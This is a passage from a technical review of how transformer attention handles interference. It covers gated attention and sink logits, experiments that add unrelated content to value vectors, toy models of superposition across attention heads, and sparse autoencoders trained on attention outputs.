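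The trend is less steady than this summary suggests. The projection gate's share rises between 10 and 50 million parameters and then levels off. Only the norm gate's share keeps rising, from 28% to 41% to 45%. The 10M models also had a context of 512 tokens, while the others had 1,024, so the clearest change with size coincides with a change in context length.

The average at 350 million parameters combines three very different training runs. The sink logit lowered the loss by 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026. The projection gate provided about 90%, 11% and 81% of the combined gain, calculated from the final losses Wang lists. The gate helped in every run, but the two mechanisms never contributed equally. At the three smaller sizes, the benefits of gating and the sink logit largely added up, with an overlap between 0.0024 and 0.0076. This can't be checked at 350 million parameters because Wang did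 not train either gate there without a sink logit.

All the gains are small. The best combination at 350 million parameters lowers the loss by 0.0193, which reduces perplexity by about 2%. At 124 million parameters, differences in accuracy on two standard benchmarks were within the variation between runs. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, give reason for caution about such results. They tested 20 changes to the transformer at 1.2 billion parameters, and only two produced improvements that remained significant after a strict statistical correction. Two changes to attention outputs had validation losses within 2–3% of the baseline's but lowered benchmark scores by 6 to 16 points.

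### A task with adjustable superposition

Because the true features of language models are unknown, Wang also built a small task in which the amount of superposition is known. One attention head sees 64 items, each containing one feature from a dictionary of random directions in 64 dimensions. The dictionary holds one, two, four or eight features per dimension. Sixteen features are relevant, and each item contains one of them with probability 0.15 and an irrelevant feature otherwise. The task is to identify which relevant features were present, using a linear readout of the head's output.

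In the main version, the keys are random tags that carry no information about the items' content. The head therefore can't direct its attention to the relevant items and has to spread it over all the items. On average, about 54 items are irrelevant. If their features are all different and each overlaps a given relevant feature by about ±1/8, these items together add noise of $\sqrt{54}/8 \approx 0.9$ times the contribution of one relevant item.

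The baseline's error rose rapidly with the number of features per dimension. Adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which is equivalent to adding a sink logit fixed at zero, did not help. The norm gate performed nearly as well as a reference model in which Wang set the value of every irrelevant item to zero.

The features all start with length 1, but the value matrix can make their lengths differ by keeping only the 16 dimensions that the relevant features span. Relevant features keep their length of 1, while a random irrelevant feature shrinks to about $\sqrt{16/64} = 0.5$. A gate that depends only on length can then separate the two with a threshold between these values.

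In a control experiment, the keys were the items themselves. The head learned to attend almost entirely to relevant items, and the gate lost its advantage because the baseline already did as well as the reference model. The gate therefore helps where attention can't avoid irrelevant content. Heads in a language model probably fall between the control and the main experiment, since their keys reflect the content of each position but have few dimensions to represent it.

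### Injecting unrelated content into trained models

In the injection experiments, Wang added interference to the values in the trained language models without training them further. For each head, Wang selected the shortest quarter of the value vectors in a sequence, which normally contribute little to the head's output. Wang then added to each one a value that the same head had computed at a random position, almost always in another text. The dose is the length of the added vector relative to the head's median value length.

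The table gives the increase in loss at 124 million parameters and the share of attention that the selected values received before the change.

| Variant | Attention on selected values | Dose 0.2 | Dose 0.4 | Dose 0.8 | Dose 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36% | 0.018 | 0.110 | 2.63 | 4.95 |
| Sink logit | 20% | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 3.16 |
| Norm gate | 44% | 0.004 | 0.042 | 4.40 | 6.82 |
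| Projection gate | 22% | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.26 | 1.89 |
| Sink logit and projection gate | 19% | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.18 | 1.77 |

The norm gate gives the clearest evidence of filtering. The model with this gate attends more to the selected values than the baseline does, yet its loss rises much less at the two lower doses. At a dose of 0.8 it does worse than the baseline, because the added content makes a short value long enough to pass the threshold. The projection gate is weak against content added along its own direction. When Wang altered the shorter half of the values, adding a vector in that direction at a dose of 0.4 raised the loss by 0.562, compared with 0.052 for a random direction.

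The sink logit protects the model without a filter, and Wang attributes this entirely to the smaller share of attention on the altered values. But that share falls only from 36% to 20%, while the damage at a dose of 0.4 falls fivefold. Part of the difference may come from the baseline's attention sink. The first token's value vector is so short that it probably falls in the selected quarter in many heads. Injecting content there spoils the position those heads use to write nothing, whereas a sink logit's empty position always has a value of zero. If so, the experiment measures how fragile attention sinks are as well as how well a model tolerates superposition.

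The loss also depends on the kind of noise. When the shorter half of the values was altered at a dose of 0.4, content from other texts raised the baseline's loss by 0.48, but random noise of the same length raised it by only 0.032. Wang found a similar, though proportionally smaller, difference in pretrained Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the largest, with the shortest quarter altered at the same dose, content from another text raised the loss by 0.78, content from elsewhere in the same text by 0.80, and random noise by 0.26. The replication shows that unrelated features in the values do damage in larger models too, but it doesn't test the remedies there because these models have no gates or sink logits.

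### What the gates remove on ordinary text

On ordinary text, token identity explains 77% to 81% of the variance in the gate values at 124 million parameters. Both gates attenuate newlines, punctuation, articles and "and" the most. The norm gate averages 0.36 to 0.43 on these tokens, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 on words such as "not", "can" and "which".

This weakens the case that the gates improve the loss by removing interference, because a gate that had only learned that commas are rarely worth copying would show much the same pattern. Wang replies that the gates also respond to injected content, which changes a value without changing its token. That test is artificial, so it doesn't show what the gates contribute on normal text. None of Wang's variants has a gate that depends only on the token. Comparing such a gate with the projection gate would show how much of the gain requires information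 beyond the token.

### Other explanations of why gates help

Bu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) introduced the projection gate in *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* and explain its benefit through training dynamics. The gradient that reaches a value is proportional to the attention on it, so when a head with nothing to write attends to the first token, training strongly shrinks that token's value. This makes the token an even safer place for unneeded attention. A gate breaks this cycle because the head can reduce its output by closing the gate, without the value having to shrink. In OPT-125m, a small language model, the gate lowered perplexity from 15.95 to 15.49, while a learned sink lowered it only to 15.92. In BERT, perplexity stayed at 4.52.

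Bu and colleagues state that their gate prevents attention sinks, and show this on a synthetic task. Wang's 124M model with the same kind of gate still put 7.1% of its attention on the first token, slightly more than the baseline, but that token's value vector had an ordinary length. Both results indicate that a gate removes the pressure to shrink the value vector. However, once the gate has made the first token harmless, training does little to move the head's attention elsewhere.

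Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested gates at a much larger scale. Their main experiments used a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active per token, trained on 400 billion tokens. The gate that worked best multiplies the head's output after the head averages the values, and it depends on the residual stream at the query position.

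| Change to attention | Perplexity | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Output gate for each dimension | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| Output gate for each head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| Value gate for each dimension | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Output gate restricted to 0.5–1 | 5.900 | 45.1% |
| Output gate independent of the input | 5.917 | 36.4% |
| Normalised head output, no gate | 5.847 | not given |

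Qiu and colleagues attribute the benefit of gating to two properties. First, a gate between the value and output matrices adds a nonlinearity to the low-rank OV circuit, which lets the head compute a wider range of functions. A gate after the output matrix doesn't add a nonlinearity between the two matrices, and it barely changed perplexity (6.017). Second, the best gates are close to zero for most inputs, which lets a head discard information irrelevant to the current query.

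In Wang's framework, the added nonlinearity is a noise filter and the disappearance of sinks reflects abstention. Normalising each head's output is hard to fit into this framework. It gives every output roughly the same length, so the head can't abstain, and it acts after the averaging, so it can't filter individual values. Yet it achieved about two thirds of the best gate's improvement, so some of the benefit of gating may be unrelated to interference.

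An output gate with a separate number for each dimension can remove one part of a mixture and keep another, which Wang's gates can't do. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, looked for this effect in a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters. They measured how much of the variation between token positions survives the gate after correcting for overall size. Patterns closely aligned with attention sinks kept 74%, and others kept 94.5%. With a single averaged gate value for all dimensions, the figures were 96% and 99%. The gate therefore changes the output's composition as well as its size, but here it removes a pattern caused by sinks, not overlap between identified features.

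Researchers disagree about whether small models can settle these questions. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) tested an output gate in small, briefly trained models. Average attention on sinks fell from 0.316 to 0.261, but it ranged from 0.089 to 0.455 across the baseline runs alone. The gates had not learned to close, so the experiment couldn't show what a working gate does. This objection doesn't apply directly to Wang's 124M models, whose gates had an attention-weighted average of about 0.5.

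It is also uncertain whether gates or sinks work better at large scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compared sink tokens with one output gate per head in a model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, trained on about 250 billion tokens. The gated model averaged 64.4 on the paper's benchmarks, and the sink-token model averaged 62.5. Both methods let a head reduce its output, but neither filters individual values, so the comparison doesn't show whether Wang's filtering gain persists at this size.

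## Superposition across attention heads: the proposal and its toy models

Crosstalk in the scores and in the values arises inside a single head, but a layer can also have too few heads. A layer with $h$ heads can form only $h$ sets of attention weights at each query position. Behaviours that attend to the same positions can share a head, because one OV circuit can move many features together, but those that attend to different positions compete for heads.

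Head superposition is the proposal that a layer stores more attention behaviours than it has heads by using a combination of heads for each behaviour. If models do this, a single head's attention pattern can be misleading because it mixes parts of several behaviours. Most of the work on the idea consists of toy models, several of which appear only in informal notes.

### Definition and look-alikes

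An attentional feature is an elementary attention behaviour that determines where to attend and what information to move. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, hypothesise that a feature can use several heads and that a head can contribute to several features. Both could happen even in a layer with enough heads for every feature, so the strict definition of superposition also requires the layer to have more attentional features than heads.

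Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) give a theoretical example in *Summing Up The Facts* with two heads, X and Y, and three tasks whose correct answers are A, B and C. When active, each head adds fixed amounts to the logits, the numbers that the model's final softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. X adds 1 to A, 2 to B and −2 to C, and Y adds 1 to A, −2 to B and 2 to C.

| Task | Active heads | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
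|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X and Y | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | X | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| C | Y | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The correct answer has the highest logit in each task, so two heads can handle three tasks. However, this causes interference, because A also gets some support in tasks B and C. If these are the only possible answers, the model gives B a probability of 72% in task B. Tripling all the outputs raises this to 95%. The scheme fails if tasks B and C occur together, because both heads are then active and the model answers A.

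A single head that does several jobs by itself can look like superposition across heads. Successor heads, for example, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but they also help with acronyms and copying. He et al. count this as evidence for superposition, but a layer with 12 heads could do 120 jobs, ten per head, without splitting any of them between heads.

Several heads may also do the same job, as when a language model has multiple induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. GPT-2 Small has several heads that copy names and others that suppress them, and Chughtai and colleagues wonder whether all of these form a single superposed head. But plain duplicates use more heads than there are jobs, which is the opposite of compression. Heads that attend to the same position can also divide the content between them, since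 each can move only $d_k$ dimensions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes heads in one layer that share the job of attending to the previous token and seem to read from mostly separate subspaces, though the measured effect is weak.

Finally, heads can together implement an exact algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a test for divisibility by 6. One circuit adds 1 to "true" for even numbers, another adds 1 to "true" for multiples of 3, and a constant adds 1.5 to "false". "True" scores higher than "false" only when both circuits contribute, so their sum gives the right answer for every number.

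They found cooperation of this kind in Pythia 2.8B, where they had hoped to find head superposition. A model probably stores more kinds of facts than it has heads, so it might combine heads to retrieve them. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others attend to "country" and promote many countries. The model predicts "Italy" because both groups promote it. In the theoretical example, the question has to switch heads on and off, but in Pythia the heads that attend to the subject respond much the same way whatever the question. For example, one still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

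Superposition therefore can't be established just by showing that several heads contribute to one output. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for example, three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance in a feature that marks questions beginning with "Which". These heads could be in superposition, but they could also duplicate one another, divide the content, or cooperate exactly. Removing one head wouldn't distinguish these cases, since the feature could weaken in all of them.

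### Skip-trigrams

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed head superposition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of notes that the company asks readers to treat like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Their toy models learn skip-trigrams, written [A]…[B]→[C], which predict C when the current token is B and A has occurred anywhere earlier. For example, in the phrase "keep … in mind", A is "keep", B is "in" and C is "mind".

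They focused on skip-trigrams that share their first token but differ in the other two, such as [0]…[1]→[4] and [0]…[2]→[5]. They call these OV-incoherent, because the correct output depends on the token the head attends from, which is not an input to the OV circuit. A single head fails on them for the same reason it can't promote both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also promoting "keep … in bay".

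Two heads have more freedom because each writes its own vector when it attends to token 0, and the current token can set their attention weights separately. This allows the theoretical example above, in which one current token activates head X, another activates head Y, and a third activates both.

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread them over the heads. In the example they illustrate, each skip-trigram used at least two heads, which they took as a reason not to study heads in isolation. They also saw signs of a regular geometry in models with many skip-trigrams, but did not yet know what algorithm the models used.

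### An exact solution with two heads

Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked out the algorithm for a simpler model and described it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*. Two heads were enough for a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams, with zero loss.

The first head always attends from the current token to itself, whether or not token 0 has occurred, and promotes the token that would complete the skip-trigram, which is 4 if the current token is 1 and 5 if it is 2. If token 0 is present, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, the second head attends to the current token and writes the negative of the first head's output.

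| Context | First head | Second head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | promotes 4 | nothing | promotes 4 |
| 0 … 2 | promotes 5 | nothing | promotes 5 |
| 1, no earlier 0 | promotes 4 | suppresses 4 | no preference |
| 2, no earlier 0 | promotes 5 | suppresses 5 | no preference |

The second head works because positions compete for attention in softmax. When token 0 is present, it draws the head's attention away from the current token, which switches off the cancellation. The two heads together compute "if 0 has occurred, complete the skip-trigram".

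This changes the feature count behind the claim of superposition. The algorithm needs only two behaviours, completing the current token's skip-trigram and cancelling that completion if token 0 is absent, even though ten skip-trigrams that start with the same token look like ten attentional features. Two heads can implement both behaviours without crosstalk.

Trained models separated the two roles less neatly, dividing the skip-trigrams between the heads. For example, the first head could promote and the second cancel when the current token is 1, with the roles reversed when it is 2. Both heads would then take part in every skip-trigram, which would fit He and colleagues' two-part description even though the algorithm is still exact. Conerly, Jermyn and Olah wrote that they were no longer certain "attention head superposition" was the best name for what they had found, at least in the strict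 sense of features as directions in activation space.

### Answers that depend on two earlier tokens

Greenspan and Wynroe (2023) built a toy model for the reverse situation, in which the current token stays the same and the answer depends on a combination of earlier tokens. They called it OV-coherent. Its vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 11. Tokens 1 to 4 are signals, 5 to 11 are noise, and 0 marks where the model must answer. Each sequence contains two signals, possibly the same one twice, and the model has to identify which pair appeared. There are ten possible pairs if order doesn't matter.

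The main model had a single attention layer with two heads of five dimensions each, no MLP layer, and a separate embedding direction for every token. It solved the task perfectly. Each head ranked the signals in a strict order and attended almost entirely to the highest-ranked one present. The first head's order was 2, 3, 4, 1, and the second head's was the reverse, so when two different signals were present, both received attention.

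The heads also used what their attention implied about the other signal. Suppose the signals are 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which it would not do if 2 were present, so it promotes only the pairs (3,3), (3,4) and (3,1). The second head attends to 4, which rules out 1, so it promotes only (4,4), (4,3) and (4,2). Only the pair of 3 and 4 is on both lists. Because the heads have exactly opposite orders of preference, their lists always share exactly one pair.

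Greenspan and Wynroe regarded this as computation in superposition, since two heads handled ten combinations. A critical comment on their work pointed out that one head can solve the task if it has at least four dimensions, enough to tell the four signals apart. The head attends equally to every signal. Each signal adds 3 to the score of the pair that repeats it, and 2 to the score of every other pair that contains it. If the signals are 3 and 4, the correct pair scores 4, (3,3) and (4,4) score 3 each, and every other pair scores at most 2. If 3 occurs twice, (3,3) scores 6 and no other pair scores more than 4.

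The ten pairs are therefore not ten attentional features that need ten heads. The comment's broader objection is that a model may spread a computation over its heads without storing more than it has room for, and an observer who doesn't recognise the algorithm can mistake it for superposition. This mistake is most likely when one describes a layer as a list of skip-trigrams, because even a single attention layer can compute functions that no such list captures.

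One of the model's two designers later accepted most of this criticism but pointed out that two heads with only one dimension each also solved the task perfectly, a harder case because the simple one-head solution isn't available. This shows how much a trained model can do with very narrow heads, but the model is short of dimensions within each head rather than short of heads.

### Five attentional features in two heads

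Jermyn, Olah and Conerly avoided having to count behaviours by building a known number into the task. They described the model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), another informal note. They generated data with five artificial attention heads, each representing one true attentional feature. The OV weights were random, fixed and sparse. For each sample, they drew a random residual stream and a sparse random attention pattern for each head. The target was the sum of the five heads' outputs after a ReLU.

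The trained model had to reproduce this target with two heads. It received the five attention patterns and learned a matrix that combined them linearly into two. The same matrix combined the five sets of OV weights into two. The model then applied the two heads to the residual stream, followed by a ReLU. Training minimised the mean squared error.

Writing out the sum shows where interference arises. Let feature $k$ have attention weights $a^{(k)}_{ij}$ and OV matrix $M_k$, and let $m_k$ be the vector of its two mixing coefficients, one for each head. Before the ReLU, the output at position $i$ is

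$$\sum_{k}\sum_{l} (m_k \cdot m_l) \sum_j a^{(k)}_{ij}\, M_l\, x_j.$$

The terms with $k = l$ are the wanted ones. In the terms with $k \neq l$, the model attends where feature $k$ should attend but moves the information that feature $l$ should move. These unwanted terms would all vanish only if the five vectors $m_k$ were mutually perpendicular, which is impossible in two dimensions.

The dot products $m_k \cdot m_l$ play the same role as the overlaps between feature directions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, so we can plot the five features as points in a plane, with one axis for each head. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly found an arrangement that they call "strongly reminiscent" of the geometry in that paper, where five sparse features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon.

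They also found that sparse OV weights were important, and that dense ones usually produced no sign of superposition. They don't explain this, but the formula suggests a reason. Suppose the features form a regular pentagon, only feature 1's pattern is active at some position, and each feature's OV matrix would write 1 to every coordinate it affects. The other four features then contribute with coefficients of 0.309, 0.309, −0.809 and −0.809.

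If the OV weights are sparse enough that each feature writes to its own coordinates, feature 1's coordinates receive the correct value of 1. The ReLU sets the negative values on two other features' coordinates to zero, leaving only small errors of 0.309 on the remaining two features' coordinates. If the OV weights are dense and all five features write to every coordinate, each coordinate receives $1 + 0.618 - 1.618 = 0$, so the interference completely cancels the wanted output. The ReLU can remove negative interference only on coordinates that don't also receive useful output.

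This explanation assumes that the values are mostly positive. If positive and negative values were equally common, opposite directions would have no advantage, and storing all five features would do no better than storing two exactly. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly say only that their numbers are random, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

He and colleagues cite the model as a direct demonstration of attention superposition. It shows that a layer can compress five attention behaviours into two heads once their attention patterns exist. However, the model's creators supplied those patterns, and the model has no queries, keys or softmax, so it provides no evidence about how attention scores form or whether a head's QK circuit could produce the required mixtures. Softmax doesn't allow some of these mixtures, because their weights can be negative and needn't sum to one. The ReLU also acts directly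 on the summed head outputs, whereas in a transformer these outputs first join the residual stream.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues say the toy model was partly why attention superposition became a research priority. In later tests on a language model, they also combine existing attention patterns linearly, and they say the core remaining problem is how those patterns form.

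### Toy models with learned attention

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) contains a case in which softmax heads learn where to attend. The model solves $N$ regression tasks from examples in its context, and each task works best with two heads of opposite sign. A short calculation indicates why. If the scores $s_j$ of $n$ examples are small, softmax gives example $j$ a weight of about

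$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + s_j - \bar{s}\right),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score. A second head with all scores reversed has weights of about $(1 - s_j + \bar{s})/n$. Subtracting its output from the first removes the constant part and leaves weights proportional to $s_j - \bar{s}$, which is what a linear prediction needs.

With $2N$ heads, the trained model uses a separate pair of heads for each task. With fewer, some heads serve more than one task. In a model with two tasks and three heads, one head was negative for both tasks but worked mainly on task 2, and another was positive for both but worked mainly on task 1. The remaining head was the negative head for task 1 and the positive head for task 2. Together, the three heads approximated the performance of separate pairs.

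This comes closer to the definition than the skip-trigram models, because the attention is learned, the shortage of heads is known, and sharing gives only an approximation. However, there are still three heads for two tasks, so features outnumber heads only if the positive and negative halves of each pair count as separate attentional features.

The evidence in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) is less direct. In the second layer of a small trained transformer, average attention to the correct token levelled off at around 0.8. When the researchers sharpened one head's attention by lowering its softmax temperature and left the other heads active, overall performance often got worse. They present this as preliminary evidence that the heads are in superposition. The result suggests that each head depends on what the others write, but exact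 cooperation would have the same effect. In the two-head skip-trigram algorithm, changing either head's output would spoil the cancellation.

### Gated attention blocks

If heads are in superposition, one could try to separate the behaviours by training a larger attention layer to imitate the original. *Gated Attention Blocks*, a preliminary write-up, does this for OV-incoherent skip-trigrams. The new layer has twice as many heads, and each has an additional gate for every pair of positions:

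$$g_{ij} = \min\!\left(1, \max(0,\; q^{g}_i\, k^{g}_j)\right).$$

Here $q^g_i$ and $k^g_j$ are single numbers that the head computes from the residual stream at the two positions. The head multiplies its attention weight $a_{ij}$ by the gate, so it moves no information between the positions when the gate is zero. The layer is trained to reproduce the original outputs, with a penalty when several heads open their gates for the same pair of positions. The penalty is higher for two half-open gates than for one fully open gate, which tends to concentrate each behaviour in a single head.

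One experiment started from a four-head model trained on five skip-trigrams, from [0]…[1]→[6] to [0]…[5]→[10]. Four of the skip-trigrams each relied on a single head, but [0]…[4]→[9] used all four. In the gated layer with eight heads, each skip-trigram had its own head, and the layer still predicted it correctly when the researchers removed any combination of the other heads. The method also worked for three skip-trigrams in two heads and four in three heads.

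It is less clear whether the gated layer recovers what the original model was doing. Two heads can solve all five skip-trigrams exactly, according to Conerly, Jermyn and Olah's analysis. A layer with eight heads and a penalty on sharing may turn a two-head algorithm into five separate rules with the same outputs, which would hide the original computation. The researchers note that they did not study whether the internal behaviours correspond. They also did not extensively compare the gated layer with one that has more heads but no gates, or gates but no penalty. Since eight heads are more than enough for five skip-trigrams, the extra heads alone might account for some of the separation.

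The penalty also covers only heads in the same layer that attend to the same position. It may miss computations like Greenspan and Wynroe's, in which heads attend to different signals, and it can't detect superposition across layers. A reader's comment on the write-up describes another difficult case, in which three tasks each have to copy more information from one token than a single head can carry. With three heads, the first task could use heads 1 and 2, the second heads 2 and 3, and the third heads 3 and 1. With six heads, each task could have its own pair. The penalty is the same in both cases because two heads are always open at once, so it doesn't push the model to separate the tasks.

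(These gates have a different purpose from the output gates of Qiu and colleagues, which involve no penalty on sharing between heads.)

### What a convincing toy model would have to show

A convincing toy model would need more attentional features than heads, however the task is described. The skip-trigram and signal-pair models both failed this test, because their tasks could be described with fewer behaviours. The designers would therefore have to prove that no algorithm using the available heads solves the task exactly, or at least search seriously for one. They would also have to let the model learn its own queries and keys under ordinary softmax, which the five-into-two model does not do.

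They could then vary how often the features occur together, which Greenspan and Wynroe did not do. If the heads are in superposition, the layer should store more features when they rarely coincide, and make most of its errors on inputs where several are active at once. An exact algorithm would make no such errors. Given enough heads, the features should also spread out until the interference disappears, even without a penalty on sharing. The errors should take the form the five-into-two formula predicts, with the layer attending where one feature should attend but moving what another should move.

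## Sparse dictionaries trained on attention values and outputs

To study attention behaviours in a trained language model, researchers first have to find them, whereas the designers of a toy model already know which ones it has to learn. One approach is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the outputs of a layer's attention heads. Each direction in the SAE's dictionary is then a candidate feature, whether it comes from one head or several.

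### One dictionary for all the heads of a layer

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, join the outputs of a layer's $H$ heads into one long vector at each token position, before the output matrix $W_O$ mixes them:

$$z = \left[y^{(1)}, y^{(2)}, \dots, y^{(H)}\right].$$

In GPT-2 Small, this vector has 768 numbers. For each feature $m$, the SAE has a reading direction $w_m$ and a writing direction $d_m$. It computes a strength for every feature and rebuilds the vector from these strengths:

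$$f_m = \text{ReLU}(w_m \cdot z + b_m), \qquad \hat z = c + \sum_m f_m\, d_m.$$

Training adjusts the directions and the offsets $b_m$ and $c$ to minimise the average over many tokens of

$$\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_m f_m.$$

The second term penalises active features, so a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Each $d_m$ has length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

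Because the attention layer itself has no ReLU, the SAE may separate features more cleanly than the model can.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) instead trains a separate SAE with 2,048 features for each head of GPT-2 Small. If three heads each write part of a feature, their SAEs record three unconnected features, whereas a joint SAE needs only one. Evidence from an image model also favours joint dictionaries. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that contributions to the model's classifications were barely more concentrated in particular heads than in random groups of dimensions.

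### Tracing a feature to heads and source tokens

The writing direction $d_m$ consists of one piece per head. The length of a head's piece, divided by the total length of all the pieces, roughly measures that head's share in the feature.

The activations on a particular text provide a second measure. Leaving out the offset, the reading of feature $m$ at position $i$ is a sum over heads and source positions:

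$$w_m \cdot z_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^{(h)}_{ij}\; w^{(h)}_m \cdot W^{(h)}_V x_j.$$

If the attention weights and the normalisation before the layer are frozen at their values on this text, each term is linear in the residual stream $x_j$. The term gives the contribution that head $h$ made by attending to position $j$. Adding up the terms by head or by position shows which heads and which tokens activated the feature.

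One can trace a feature further back by splitting $x_j$ into its own features or into the outputs of earlier layers. In the text "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", Kissane and colleagues traced a feature at "She" back to the token "anda", where the layer read one feature for names ending in "anda" and another for "Amanda" itself.

This tracing stops at the MLP layers because they are not linear. Transcoders can extend it through these layers by approximating each one with sparse features. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* notes that direct connections between transcoder features become linear when attention weights are frozen.

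Superposition can make the two measures of a head's share disagree. Suppose a layer has two heads with one dimension each. Feature A lies entirely in the first head, with direction (1, 0), while feature B uses both, with direction (0.6, 0.8). To read A without picking up B, the SAE needs the reading direction (1, −0.75). When both features are present at strength 1, the first head contributes 1.6 to the reading of A and the second contributes −0.6. The second head's contribution only cancels the crosstalk from B, but it makes the head seem to help represent A.

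### What the dictionaries contain

Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs for three models, including GELU-2L, a small two-layer transformer.

| Model | Layers | Features in dictionary | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L | second | 16,384 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small | all 12 | 24,576 or 49,152 | 3 to 21 | 76% to 99% | 60% to 97% |
| Gemma 2B | layer 6 | 16,384 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

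"Loss recovered" is the share of the loss increase from setting a layer's output to zero that the model avoids by using the SAE's reconstruction instead. If zeroing the output raises the loss by 0.10 and using the reconstruction raises it by 0.02, the SAE recovers 80%. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zero may be too harsh a baseline, which would make the reconstructions look better than they are.

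Two of the researchers produced the interpretability figures by inspecting 30 randomly chosen features per layer and looking for a clear pattern in the texts that activate each one. They left out features that almost never activate. With so few features, the uncertainty is large. For example, the 60% for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small has a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 77%.

One feature in GELU-2L predicts "board" when the current token was followed by "board" earlier in the text. A single induction head accounts for 94% of its variance. Strong activations fit the description almost perfectly, but weak ones include many false positives. Kissane and colleagues suggest that their automatic test for the pattern was too strict, that the dictionary was too small, or that overlap between features caused some of the weak activations.

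The same layer contains the feature for questions that begin with "Which", and three heads contribute substantially to it. It is active for roughly the first ten tokens after "Which", unless punctuation ends the question sooner, and it raises the probability of a question mark. Tracing the contributions of all heads to their source tokens shows that "Which" tokens explain over 50% of the feature's variance, and over 95% when its activation exceeds 2.

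The feature therefore has a clear source and effect even though no single head produces it. But the heads may not all do the same thing. In one text with two occurrences of "Which", one of the main heads attended mostly to the later occurrence and another about equally to both. The dictionary may have combined several similar behaviours into one feature because their outputs usually occur together.

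The dictionaries also revealed a difference between GPT-2 Small's two induction heads in layer 5, which had looked like duplicates. The features most closely associated with one head suggested that it copies what came next only when at least two tokens match. Kissane and colleagues tested this without the SAE by changing texts so that only the last token still matched. This head's average attention to the token it would otherwise copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's was still 0.43.

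In a second test, Kissane and colleagues returned to the sentences about "Mary and John", in which one name is repeated and the model has to predict the other. Three SAE features suggested that the model tracks whether the repeated name first came before or after "and". They changed the names, added filler text and altered the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but preserved its order relative to "and". When they replaced the attention outputs in two layers with those from the changed sentences, the model kept 93% of its preference for the correct name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. However, the reconstructions in layer 0 and the later layers distorted the model's behaviour on this task, so they could not follow the whole computation through SAE features.

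They also inspected the ten features most closely associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have more than one role. This supports the half of the hypothesis that says heads serve several features, but not the half that says features use several heads, because selecting the features that depend most on one head makes it easy to miss behaviours that use several.

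Researchers can now study larger models without training their own dictionaries. For example, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a download page for SAEs trained on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model, lists attention-output dictionaries for every layer. Four layers have a wider choice of dictionary sizes and L0 values.

### Values in two layers

In their informal notes, Jermyn and colleagues describe SAEs trained on the values of all heads in a layer of an 18-layer model. They trained one SAE on layer 4, another on layer 10, and a third on the joined values of both layers. They chose the layers with the clearest induction heads.

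Across a wide range of sparsity penalties, the joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined to reach the same error. This would be expected if nearly all the active features occurred in both layers. For example, if the same 20 features are active in both layers at a token, the separate SAEs have 40 active features in total and the joint SAE has 20. Jermyn and colleagues consider the result significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers. Some of their cross-layer SAEs for attention outputs also achieved lower error at the same sparsity.

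The residual stream could explain this sharing without any cooperation between heads in different layers. A feature present before layer 4 may still be there before layer 10, so the value matrices of both layers can read it, and the heads might use it for unrelated purposes. A value SAE cannot distinguish this from cooperation, because it contains no attention weights. A joint SAE for the residual streams at the same two layers would be a useful comparison. If it also halved the number of active features, the value SAE's result would reveal little about attention in particular.

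A joint SAE can also use fewer features by merging those that usually occur together. If "French" in layer 4 nearly always accompanies "Paris" in layer 10, a single direction can represent both. The relative sizes of the dictionaries could also matter, but they are not in the notes.

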